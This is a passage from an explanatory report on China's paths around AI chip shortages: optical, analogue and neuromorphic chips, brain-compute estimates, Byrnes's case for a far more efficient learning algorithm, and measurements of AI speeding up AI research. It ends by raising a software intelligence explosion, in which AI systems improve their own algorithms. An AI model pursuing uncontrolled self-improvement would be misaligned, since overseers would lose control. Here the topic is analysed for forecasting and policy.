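Any of these developments would still leave Huawei short of wafers. If stacking doubled the speed of every Ascend chip and Huawei could still make as many as it does now, Nvidia's 25-fold lead in 2026 would fall to about 12-fold, but Huawei would need about twice as many processor wafers. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its most advanced processes to another Chinese manufacturer, Hua Hong, at the government's direction, so capacity may grow faster than SMIC could manage alone.

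## Optical, analogue and brain-like chips

Huawei's chips, stacked or not, rely on the limited output of the few Chinese factories that can make dense transistors. Other kinds of hardware might avoid that shortage. Photonic chips multiply with light, analogue in-memory chips multiply inside the memory that holds the model, and neuromorphic chips imitate nerve cells, which fire only occasionally. Engineers have built working chips of all three kinds, several in older factories. But they use nearly all of these chips to run finished models, which is much easier than training them.

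### One multiplication, done three ways

The basic step in a neural network multiplies a list of inputs by a matrix of weights, which make up most of the model's parameters. Suppose the inputs are 0.8 and 0.5, and the rows of the matrix are (0.5, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.6). The two outputs are

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.50

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.38

A GPU fetches the four weights from memory and does the arithmetic with transistors.

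A photonic chip turns the inputs into two laser beams of different colours, with brightness 0.8 and 0.5. Each beam passes a tiny ring that removes an adjustable share of one colour. For the first output, the rings let through 50% of the first beam and 20% of the second. A detector collects the remaining light from both beams and produces a current proportional to the total, 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50. More rings and another detector produce the second output, 0.38, at the same time, and converters turn both currents into digital numbers. *What is next for LLMs?* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) also describes a design that splits each beam in two, delays one half slightly and recombines them. The delay controls how much light leaves by each exit, and a mesh of these devices can multiply by a whole matrix.

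The chip saves energy because passing light through a ring takes almost none. A matrix with N rows and N columns requires N² multiplications, but the chip converts only N inputs into light and N outputs back. With 128 rows and columns, it does 64 multiplications per conversion, but with two it does only one and saves no energy.

An analogue in-memory chip stores each weight as the conductance of a memory cell, which is how easily the cell lets current through. The chip turns the inputs into voltages, and the current through each cell equals voltage times conductance. Currents that flow into the same wire add up, so the first wire again carries 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50. This chip needs converters too, but its weights never move. That saves the most when a model generates text, because a GPU then fetches every active weight again for each new token. It saves less in pretraining, where a GPU uses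 each weight it fetches on thousands of tokens.

A neuromorphic chip converts the inputs into pulses called spikes. Over ten time steps, the first input fires eight times and the second five times. Each time an input fires, the chip adds the matching weight to a running total in each receiving unit. When a unit's total reaches 1, the unit fires and its total drops by 1. The first receiving unit collects 8 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.2 = 5.0 and fires five times in ten steps, which represents 0.5. The second collects 3.8 and fires three times, which gives 0.3 instead of 0.38. More time steps would reduce this rounding error.

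Neuromorphic chips save work because an input that doesn't fire requires almost no computation. If 5% of the inputs to a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix fire at each step, the chip does 50,000 additions per step. A GPU would do a million multiplications and a million additions, but only once. After 20 steps, the neuromorphic chip has also done a million additions and lost most of its advantage.

### How the chips compare with an H100

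*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) lists the specifications of several of these chips. Intel's Loihi 2 and the European SpiNNaker2 are neuromorphic. IBM's HERMES is an analogue in-memory chip with a fast mode and a more precise one. The table uses the paper's figures, except that it halves the H100's speed to exclude multiplications by zero that the chip can skip.

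| Chip | Process node (nm) | Speed (trillion operations/s) | Speed per watt | Chips needed to match one H100 | Silicon needed, relative to one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 5 | 1,979 | 2.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Loihi 2 | 7 | 33.9 | 15 | 58 | 2.2 |
| SpiNNaker2 | 22 | 4.6 | 6.4 | 430 | 4.6 |
| HERMES, fast mode | 14 | 63.1 | 9.8 | 31 | 5.5 |
| HERMES, precise mode | 14 | 16.1 | 2.5 | 123 | 22 |

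SpiNNaker2 is made with a process several generations older than the H100's, yet does more than twice as many operations per watt. A country with plenty of older factories might accept using almost five times as much silicon. However, the comparison overstates the small chips' advantage, because the H100's 700 watts also power 80 GB of memory, which they lack. HERMES's precise mode has only a quarter of the speed and efficiency of its fast mode.

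Photonic chips have not yet matched the H100's efficiency. Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* (2025) describes a processor that does 65.5 trillion operations a second, in a 16-bit format, on about 80 watts. That is 0.8 trillion per watt, about the same as Nvidia's A100 from 2020, compared with 1.4 trillion for the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. This is respectable for a processor whose electronics are made on a 12-nanometre process. But it has 50 billion transistors, compared with the H100's 80 billion, and runs at a fifteenth of the H100's speed. Even if it could train models at 40% utilisation, completing a 10^26 FLOP run in 90 days would take about 490,000 of these processors.

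Most of those transistors control the optics, convert signals and hold data. *Photonic-Electronic Integrated Circuits for High-Performance Computing and AI Accelerators* (Ning, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) points out that these tasks use considerable energy, and that optical parts are far larger than modern transistors. Lightmatter itself accepts that moving data would still limit efficiency even if arithmetic used almost no energy. For example, if arithmetic accounts for 60% of a computer's energy use, eliminating that use improves overall efficiency only 2.5-fold.

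### Why training is harder than running a model

Training requires about six operations per parameter for each token. Two are for the forward pass, which produces the prediction. Two send the error backwards through the layers, and two combine that error with each layer's stored inputs to work out how to change the weights. The more of these steps stay on ordinary chips, the less the new hardware can save.

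| What the new hardware does | Operations left for digital chips | Largest possible saving in digital arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing until a digital computer has trained the model | 6 | None |
| The forward pass | 4 | 1.5-fold |
| The forward and backward passes | 2 | 3-fold |
| Everything | 0 | No fixed limit |

Photonic researchers mostly train a network on a digital computer and then copy the weights to the chip, as in the top row, according to the review *Beyond Silicon* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Chinese researchers may have solved optical computing's biggest headache* that a Chinese team trains models this way on a "digital twin", a detailed simulation of its optical machine. The method reduces the time researchers need on delicate equipment, but it does not help a developer who is short of training chips. Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues (2024) observe in *Training of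 Physical Neural Networks* that the method can only be as fast as the digital computer, and that it usually takes much more computation than training an ordinary network because the computer also has to simulate the physics.

Copying the weights loses some accuracy as well, since no chip exactly matches its simulation. In *LightIN*, a paper on a programmable photonic chip, a one-layer network sorted 150 flowers into three species with 94.67% accuracy on a digital computer and 93.33% on the chip, a difference of two flowers. Physics-aware training uses the real device for the forward pass and a digital model for the backward pass. This lets the training adapt to the device's flaws, but four of the six operations stay digital.

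#### Precision and noise

The last two operations are the hardest to move because they need high precision. The change to a weight is an average of contributions from many examples, and these largely cancel out. If one example contributes +10.0 and another −9.9, the sum is 0.1, so a 1% error in either number is about as large as the sum. Wu, Gokmen and colleagues (2026) tested this on a digital computer in *Making Analog Training Scale*. Storing weights or layer outputs as 8-bit numbers did almost no harm, but storing the error signals and proposed changes as 8-bit numbers badly damaged training. They therefore use analogue memory for the forward and backward passes and digital chips for the rest, which limits the saving to threefold.

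Making an analogue device more precise takes much more energy. In a photonic chip, some of the noise comes from the random arrival of photons, the particles of light. Each extra bit of precision requires halving this noise relative to the signal, which takes four times as much light, so going from 8 bits to 11 would take 64 times as much.

The converters lose precision too. If a chip adds 128 products, each between −1 and 1, the total can lie anywhere from −128 to 128. An 8-bit converter divides that range into 256 steps of size 1, although most totals are within a few units of zero. Lightmatter's engineers amplify the signal before converting it and divide by the same factor afterwards. Amplifying it eightfold gives steps of 0.125, but the converter then cuts off any total above 16 or below −16. Like DeepSeek's engineers, they also rescale numbers in blocks. Together these techniques make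 the processor accurate enough to run several well-known models without retraining, but Lightmatter does not report training any model on it.

#### Rewriting weights

Training changes every weight at every step. In analogue memory, a controller does this by sending electrical pulses to each cell. The effect of a pulse varies, and a pulse in one direction often changes the weight more than a pulse in the other. The controller also can't make a change smaller than one pulse, so if a pulse moves a weight by about 0.01, a training update of 0.003 is too small to apply. Wu and colleagues add up such small changes in digital memory until they amount to a full pulse.

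That solution still needs much of the ordinary memory to store the accumulated changes and the running averages that the training rule uses. Slower memory might be enough, because the system needs these values only once per training step. If so, the design would relieve China's shortage of high-bandwidth memory, but not its overall need for memory.

Repeated rewriting during training could also wear out the chips' memory cells. A run with 42 trillion tokens in batches of 40 million would take about a million steps. Some experimental cells that Katti and colleagues describe survive more than a billion rewrites, but others wear out much sooner.

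#### Storing intermediate results

A computer also has to store each layer's inputs until the error signal returns to that layer, and a chip cannot easily store light. Light in a silicon channel travels about 75 metres in a microsecond but loses most of its strength within several centimetres. Photonic systems therefore convert intermediate results into electrical form and keep them in ordinary memory.

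Lightmatter calls dense memory for such systems an unresolved challenge, and Li and colleagues think photonic chips need breakthroughs in memory before they can handle large language models. Lightmatter's processor holds only four 128 × 128 matrices, or about 65,000 weights, at a time, so it would have to replace them about six million times to run text once through a model with 400 billion parameters. Attention adds to the problem because it multiplies matrices that depend on the text, which the chip cannot load in advance. *Neuromorphic photonic computing with an electro-optic analog memory* describes a chip with small electrical memories beside its optical rings. These shorten the distance data has to travel but do not store light.

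Neuromorphic chips have a further difficulty with the backward pass. Ordinary training calculates how much the output would change if a weight changed slightly. In a spiking network, a slight change usually has no effect because a unit either fires or doesn't, so researchers substitute a smooth curve that approximates the unit's behaviour. Katti and colleagues report that spiking networks remain hard to train and program, and that their software is immature. Loihi and SpiNNaker can learn on the chip, but developers train models for most other neuromorphic processors on GPUs.

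### What the demonstrations have achieved

Wu and colleagues trained transformers with up to 123.6 million parameters on text from the web, in a simulation of analogue hardware based on measurements of real memory cells. Most earlier analogue training studies stopped at a few million parameters. Assuming the usual Chinchilla ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, the largest run took around 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP, which one H100 could do in about an hour and a quarter. A 10^26 FLOP run is 55 million times as large.

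The results are encouraging at that scale. With an older analogue method, the loss stayed at about 10.8, which is what a model gets by guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens. With the new method, a medium-sized model reached 4.87, compared with 4.55 for ordinary digital training. As the number of parameters, N, increased, loss fell almost as quickly with analogue training (in proportion to N^(−0.231)) as with digital (N^(−0.238)). By that formula, an analogue model would need about a third more parameters and about 1.8 times the compute to match a digital one. Developers would accept that if the hardware were ten times as efficient. But the simulation assumed very precise converters and left out the energy, space and time they would use, so it can't show whether analogue training would use less overall.

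*Integrated photonic deep neural network with end-to-end on-chip backpropagation training* (Ashtiani, Idjadi and Kim, 2025) describes the work on real hardware that came closest to the bottom row of the table above. The three Nokia Bell Labs researchers did every calculation of a small network's training on a single photonic chip. The network learned two simple classification tasks as well as an ideal digital model, despite manufacturing flaws in the chip. This proves that the whole process can work in one device, but not that it can work in a large one.

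Other optical training results are also small. The review *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* (2025) lists one system that recognised handwritten digits with 92% accuracy, well below that of ordinary programs. In July 2026, *Bio-inspired backpropagation-free training for optical neural networks* reported 94%, but on only four of the ten digits. Machines that send light through open space can be much bigger. *Online training and pruning of multi-wavelength photonic neural networks* mentions some with a million neurons, where training on the device is used to correct for misaligned parts.

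Chinese groups are among the most active in the field. Nanowerk's *Photonic chips enable real time learning in spiking neural networks* (2026) reports that a team at Xidian University built a pair of chips that do reinforcement learning with light, including the steps that usually need electronics. The chips' energy efficiency is comparable to a GPU's, which would not by itself justify switching. *Beyond Autoregression* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used 16 analogue chips made on a 28-nanometre process to run language models, not to train them. An ordinary language model cannot revise a token once it has written it, so one noisy result can spoil everything that follows. Models that revise a whole passage several times tolerated 1.4 to 3 times as much noise in the weights. If analogue hardware succeeds, it may therefore suit a different kind of model from today's.

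Claims of large speed-ups usually concern one operation or an unusual task. *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (Liu, Hua and colleagues, 2026) reports that PACE, a photonic processor built by the Shanghai company Lightelligence, is about 100 times as fast as commercial GPUs at Ising problems, which involve finding the best combination of many linked yes-or-no choices. All five authors work for Lightelligence. Ising problems suit PACE because it can feed each result straight back in as the next input, and because a little random noise helps the search. For ordinary AI arithmetic, PACE multiplies by a 64 × 64 matrix. Even if it did so once every nanosecond, it would have less than 1% of an H100's speed.

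In July 2026 a headline in the South China Morning Post credited Peking University with a 100-fold faster optical chip (Zhang, *China supercharges AI with 100-fold faster optical chip breakthrough*). The system uses light only to carry data between standard electronic chips, which still do all the computing (Łysoń, *Przyspieszyli kluczową technologie ponad sto razy. Chiny połączyły chipy światłem*, 2026). The speed-up applies to running a model that the team had spread over several chips (TechNews, *中國光學晶片又一突破！新光互連系統助 AI 推論速度增 100 倍、算力僅需 1/9*, 2026). It does not mean the chips calculate faster. But better optical links could help anyone who wants to connect thousands of weak chips, as Huawei does. Lightmatter now concentrates on links too.

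### From the laboratory to the factory

A new technology reaches volume production quickly when existing factories can make it without much change. Toshiba presented flash memory in 1984, and Intel was selling it by 1988. Google started designing its first AI chip in 2013 and had it working in data centres by 2015, because an ordinary manufacturing process could make the chip despite its unusual design. Changing the transistor took longer. Researchers at Berkeley described the FinFET, a transistor with a raised fin, in 1998, and Intel started mass production in 2011. New manufacturing equipment can take longest. The Japanese researcher Hiroo Kinoshita showed the first images made by extreme ultraviolet lithography in 1986, but TSMC did not use it in volume production until 2019.

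Some promising technologies are never widely adopted. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* recalls that IBM and Bell Labs invested heavily in X-ray lithography in the 1980s, when experts thought that printing chips with ordinary light was near its limit. Improvements to the existing method made X-ray lithography unnecessary. Researchers also explored optical computing seriously from the 1960s to the 1980s, until silicon chips surpassed it, according to Wanjek (2026), in *These Japanese Researchers Hope AI Developers See the Light*.

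The current attempt is about a decade old. In 2017 Yichen Shen, Nicholas Harris and colleagues at MIT showed that a photonic chip could recognise spoken vowels. Shen went on to found Lightelligence and Harris to found Lightmatter, and in 2025 both companies published the processors described above. Progress from a toy problem to modest models took eight years. Neuromorphic chips have progressed no faster. In 2014 IBM unveiled TrueNorth, which had a million artificial neurons, and has since retired it.

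Katti and colleagues think analogue and neuromorphic designs could plausibly improve energy efficiency 10- to 100-fold over the next 10 to 20 years, but don't expect them to join GPUs in data centres soon. The training results suggest a similar wait. Wu and colleagues simulated an analogue run of 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP. If the largest run grew tenfold every year from there, it would take almost eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP, and someone would first have to build the hardware.

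### Why China might take another path

CSIS warns against assuming that China will follow the same route as the United States and its allies. China became a leader in electric cars without first mastering petrol engines, and Huawei overtook older telephone companies by betting on internet calls. Export controls give China a reason to look for alternatives, while an American company that can buy Nvidia's chips has less reason to spend ten years on a device that might never beat them. CSIS expects China to invest in areas where controls are weak or absent, such as neuromorphic computing.

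In June 2026, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Lightelligence opened a laboratory for photonic computing. Jiang (2026), in *Facing US chip curbs, China launches photonics lab to power AI*, presents it as part of an effort to get around US restrictions. The laboratory's director, Zou Weiwen, calls the technology an important route to more computing power but acknowledges that fundamental scientific problems remain. Lightelligence can raise money from investors, as its shares rose by roughly 380% on their first day of trading in Hong Kong, according to Stan (2026), in *China opens photonic computing lab to bypass US chip curbs*.

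Manufacturing is a stronger argument than funding. PACE's control chip and the analogue chips that Feng and colleagues used were made on 28-nanometre processes, and the photonic chip with built-in memory was made on a 90-nanometre one. Chinese factories can make such chips without the equipment that export controls deny them, and doing so would not use up wafers needed for Huawei's phones and Ascend chips. Optical parts gain little from finer processes because the wavelength of light limits how small they can be. The supporting electronics do gain, however, and a fast photonic processor may need a lot of them, as Lightmatter's does with its 50 billion transistors.

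Hardware that can only run models could still free up chips for training. Chinese developers could use it to serve their users and keep their Nvidia chips for training runs. It might also generate the task attempts needed for reinforcement learning, since in-memory computing saves the most when a model generates text. The hardware would need new weights after each round of learning, but loading them is far less demanding than training the model. If a developer uses half of its chips to generate text, moving all of that work to other hardware would double the number available for everything else. This would help, but the gain is small compared with the 25-fold difference between Huawei's output and Nvidia's.

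A larger surprise would require a device that can do all of training, and a head start in making it. CSIS thinks that China might hide a major advance and that the United States might learn of it only one or two years later. A laboratory could keep a secret that long, but making hundreds of thousands of new devices would involve factories, suppliers and software developers, which are harder to hide. Rivals would also have experience to draw on. IBM, Intel, Nokia and Lightmatter have built optical, analogue or brain-like chips, and *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's analogue optical computer. CSIS also acknowledges that China may concentrate its money on the wrong technologies, as IBM and Bell Labs did with X-rays.

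## Whether a far more efficient way of learning could be found

A better way of learning could make most of today's training calculations unnecessary, whereas new hardware would make them cheaper. People who think such a method exists usually point to the human brain. A child who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 200 million by the age of 18. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times as much.

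### The compute of a childhood

Learning from less text doesn't necessarily take less compute, because the brain might do far more work on each word. Comparing the two requires an estimate of the brain's speed. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, tried four ways of estimating it. The most direct one counts signals between nerve cells:

brain's speed ≈ synapses × signals per synapse per second × operations per signal

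The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each carries 0.1 to 1 signals a second on average. Carlsmith assumed that reproducing the effect of each signal would take 1 to 100 operations. Multiplying these ranges gives 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. After consulting more than 30 experts, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations a second would be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. That is about the theoretical speed of one H100.

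Eighteen years is 5.7 × 10^8 seconds. The table multiplies this by each estimate and compares the result with OpenAI's Astra run, estimated at 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP. The H100s run at 40% utilisation, as in the earlier examples.

| Brain's speed (operations/s) | Operations in 18 years | H100s needed to do them in 90 days | Astra's compute, relative to a childhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 5.7 × 10^21 | 2 | 170,000 times |
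| 10^15 | 5.7 × 10^23 | 185 | 1,700 times |
| 10^17 | 5.7 × 10^25 | 18,500 | 17 times |

On the middle estimate, a developer could do as much computing in three months as a human brain does during childhood, using a quarter of the number of chips at which the new US rental rule starts to require a licence.

### How far the comparison holds

The range is so wide that the brain may not be evidence for a large shortcut. At 10^17 operations a second, a childhood takes more than half of 10^26 FLOP, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below 10^26. Carlsmith also left a chance of under 10% that matching the brain takes more than 10^21 operations a second. A childhood would then need about 600 times as much compute as Astra.

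An 18-year-old has also learned much less than Astra has. To match a frontier model in law, medicine, programming and dozens of languages, a brain-like system would have to train for far longer than one childhood. If it needed a thousand times as long, most of the 1,700-fold saving would be gone.

People probably learn more from each word than language models do, although the gap in data is smaller if one counts what children see. If each eye sends the brain ten million bits a second, a child receives several hundred terabytes through each eye by age 18, more than all of V4-Pro's training text. But much of that is repetitive, and people who are blind from birth learn to speak and reason as well as anyone else.

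Evolution complicates the comparison further, because hundreds of millions of years of selection shaped the brain before birth. Genes can contain the rules by which the brain learns and the drives that direct its attention, but they can't contain most of what an adult knows. The human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, and V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters would fill about 2,000 times as much space, even at one byte each. Evolution is therefore more like the years of experiments that an AI developer does before the final training run, which corresponds to childhood. A developer that knew the brain's learning rules could skip those experiments, but nobody knows the rules yet.

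The brain is reasonable evidence that a much more efficient way of learning is physically possible. But it is a poor guide to how hard that method is to find, since evolution's search was enormous and neuroscientists have studied the brain for decades without working out how it learns.

### The case that someone will find it

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025), who studies the safety of brain-like AI, expects someone to find a far more efficient way of learning. ("Foom" is slang for a sudden leap to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything.) He starts from the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of nerve cells. Byrnes thinks the whole cortex runs more or less one learning algorithm, which starts from a random state and accounts for most of human intelligence. The algorithm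 has to be simple enough to fit in the genome. It also had little time to change after humans split from chimpanzees, yet people with the same brain design went on to invent farming, science and rockets.

Byrnes believes that language models lack this algorithm and that developers make up for it with vast amounts of compute and engineering. With the right algorithm, a human-level system could be trained and run on about one gaming graphics card. Byrnes puts the training compute at a thousandth of what language models used in 2022. A thousandth of GPT-4's estimated training compute, for example, would occupy six to ten H100s for 90 days. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford that. Byrnes also expects at most two years, and perhaps 30 person-years of work, between the first impressive results and superintelligence. Byrnes guesses that the first human-level system of this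 kind is probably 5 to 25 years away.

If anything like this is possible, limits on large data centres won't prevent it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, therefore favours very low limits. In 2025 its researchers proposed an international agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor every cluster of more than 16 H100s. They argue that nobody knows how little compute a dangerous system needs, and that better algorithms keep lowering the amount. The agreement would therefore also restrict research on more efficient methods. Even this limit might only delay a brain-like system, since 16 H100s at 40% utilisation could do a childhood's computing, on Carlsmith's middle estimate, in almost three years. The institute's case doesn't depend on Byrnes being right, because even a modest chance of a large shortcut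 makes a high limit risky.

### Replies to Byrnes

Sceptics ask why nobody has found such a valuable algorithm already. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with so much money at stake, but names some inventions that could have come years earlier, such as Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that remains unsolved despite a million-dollar prize, though its proof may seem simple in hindsight.

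That comparison now supports Byrnes less. Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026) reports that in November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude published a proof of the hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Such proofs are much longer than ordinary ones, but even so, this one does not look like a simple idea that everyone had overlooked. It is better evidence that language models can become more than useful research tools, which Byrnes doubted. If they can solve a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for over 160 years, they might also find a better way of learning.

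Another objection is that an unfinished version of the algorithm would already be useful, so large companies would notice it and put money and chips into it long before a small group could finish it. Byrnes answers that language models became useful early because they imitate human text. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, so it might not do anything a language model can't until it is almost complete. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that level took little more.

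The new method might also resemble current ones enough for the leading companies to adopt it quickly. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* predicts that human-level AI will use neural networks, because the brain is one, and probably deep learning (the training of networks with many layers). Companies that already have the chips, software and engineers for deep learning would have a head start. Researchers have designed several alternatives to the transformer, such as Mamba, that perform about as well but not clearly better. Some people take this as evidence that scale matters more than design, although the alternatives may share a limitation that the brain lacks.

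Even if Byrnes is right about the algorithm, chips would still be valuable. Byrnes lists ways to improve on the human brain, including more neurons, higher speed and many copies that share what they learn, and all of them take computing power. A developer with 300,000 chips could do much more of this than one with 30. A small developer would therefore lose its advantage once others learned the method, unless it had already built something no rival could overtake. Byrnes thinks a small developer could do that, because the final stage would be so short.

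### AI systems as researchers

The long human search for a better algorithm is weaker evidence about the future if AI systems take over much of the searching. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how well they do part of that work, designing experiments and drawing conclusions from the results. Each of its eight tasks is an open-ended research problem. The model under test chooses which experiments to run, and a separate coding agent, the same for every model, runs them and reports the results. A run stops after 40 hours of H100 time or 120 hours of elapsed time.

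Sherburn compared 20 models with 24 human experts, taking the best expert attempt at each task as the standard. The score is a compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = experiment compute the expert needed ÷ experiment compute the model needed for the same result

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, and each run cost about a thirtieth as much as a human run. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and about every three months after that (1.7 to 5.0).

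A laboratory with 1,000 chips and a multiplier of 2.3 could learn as much as human experts would with 2,300 chips. The test's budget is also realistic for a major discovery, since it would cover all the experiments in the original transformer paper. But the recent acceleration is in the compute needed to match an expert. Measured by final results, performance has doubled every 14.6 months with no change in the trend. Newer models seem to reach a good result much sooner without a corresponding improvement in their final results, and finding a new way of learning would require better final results.

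Finding a far more efficient way of learning would also require choosing the right problem, which TasteVal does for the model. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a related skill by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. It kept 92 pairs on which experienced researchers mostly agreed. Human researchers matched the preferred answer an estimated 77% of the time and Claude Fable 5 only 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Safety proposals differ from ideas for training methods, but the result suggests that models are worse at choosing a research direction than at following one.

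### What METR found at Anthropic

The best outside evidence on whether AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

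The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Including unreleased models also affects the result. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, based on public models alone, one could argue for a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change of pace.

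*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the information could help other developers go faster. Anthropic evidently thinks it has methods that rivals would want.

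Other evidence points the same way. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that this implies each researcher's effective output more than doubled, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions.

### Whether reinforcement learning explains the speed-up

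Anthropic's acceleration may have a more ordinary cause than AI assistance. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, argues that OpenAI went through the same change a year earlier. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when they sped up by about the same amount. If AI assistance had caused a further acceleration, the frontier should be moving four times as fast as before 2024, but each company seems to have doubled its pace only once.

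Earlier measurements are consistent with this. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of the four measures of AI capability it examined, seemingly because of reasoning models. A single change of slope fitted those three best, as one would expect from a one-off innovation. If AI kept speeding up its own progress, the curve should keep getting steeper.

The explanation matters for forecasts because the effect of reinforcement learning may fade. A company that spends 1% of its training compute on reinforcement learning can increase that compute tenfold without noticeably enlarging the whole run. Once the share reaches half, another tenfold increase requires several times as many chips. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post on the length of tasks that models can complete, predicted for this reason that progress would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

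OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026. Delayed human research and larger runs may account for much of the speedup, but reinforcement learning can't explain it. AI assistance probably contributed at both companies, but there isn't enough public evidence to separate its effect from improvements that would have happened anyway.

OpenAI expects more to come. In the article that published those losses, Pachocki suggested that a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining, similar to the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably arrive as soon as 2027. Huxiu reports that the article's supporting evidence includes contributions from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to insights about pretraining, and a rise in the share of two- to four-hour tasks that agents complete on their own, from 23% in March to 46% in October. These facts show that AI systems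 are doing more of the work, but the pace of advances would also depend on how quickly researchers can test ideas. A computer can check a finished mathematical proof without building anything, whereas testing a new training method requires chips to train models.

### Whether experiments would still need chips

Economists would ask whether research labour and experiment compute are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, a laboratory with plenty of AI researchers can think harder and run fewer experiments. If they are complements, extra researchers soon have nothing to do but wait for chips. A standard formula covers both cases:

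research output = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, 1 ÷ (1 − ρ), which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. When the elasticity is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of (labour × compute). The table starts from a laboratory whose labour, compute and output are all 1, and changes one input at a time.

| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with a tenth of the compute |
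|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 0.32 |
| 2 (substitutes) | 4.3 | 30 | 0.43 |

If labour and compute are complements, no amount of extra labour can more than double the output. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, labour and compute were substitutes. When they allowed for the possibility that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, so that each one needs more compute, the two were complements. Four companies over ten years provide too little data to tell which model is right.

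A developer short of chips would gain less from substitution than the last column suggests if its researchers are AI systems, because these also run on chips. With a tenth of the leader's chips, a laboratory can run only a tenth as many AI researchers of the same kind and a tenth as many experiments, so in this formula its output is a tenth of the leader's, whatever the elasticity. Human researchers need no chips, which softens this result for now, but they will soften it less as AI systems do more of the work.

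#### How much labour a doubling takes

METR's estimate gives a rough idea of how much compute limits research today. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra worked out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must have become if AI assistance doubled overall progress. Progress comes from both training compute and better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, methods have to supply the entire increase, so

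speed-up in methods = 2 + (earlier growth from compute ÷ earlier growth from methods)

This comes to 3 if the two used to contribute equally, and 2.5 if methods contributed twice as much. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3. At an elasticity of 1, output grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to increase 4- to 9-fold. New ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra guesses that labour has to increase about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally reported a 12-fold speed-up from internal models.

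On these figures, a tenfold increase in research labour has bought a doubling of progress. Chips are limiting research without stopping it. The calculation assumes that experiment compute grew no faster than usual, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, doubts that. A company whose researchers suddenly have ten times as many ideas has a strong incentive to buy more chips to test them. Tadepalli uses a similar formula:

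software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If both inputs grow in proportion, labour accounts for 55% of the gain. Multiplying that by METR's 80% attributes about 44% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Tadepalli infers the growth in experiment compute from incentives rather than from Anthropic's records, so the exact share is uncertain. But the company's total spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year, which makes the inference plausible. If the inference is right, restricting experiment compute would slow AI-driven research considerably.

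#### Progress with a fixed number of chips

Some researchers worry about a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without any more chips. If that happened at a small developer, it could be the largest shortcut of all. Whether it happens depends on a ratio that Davidson calls r:

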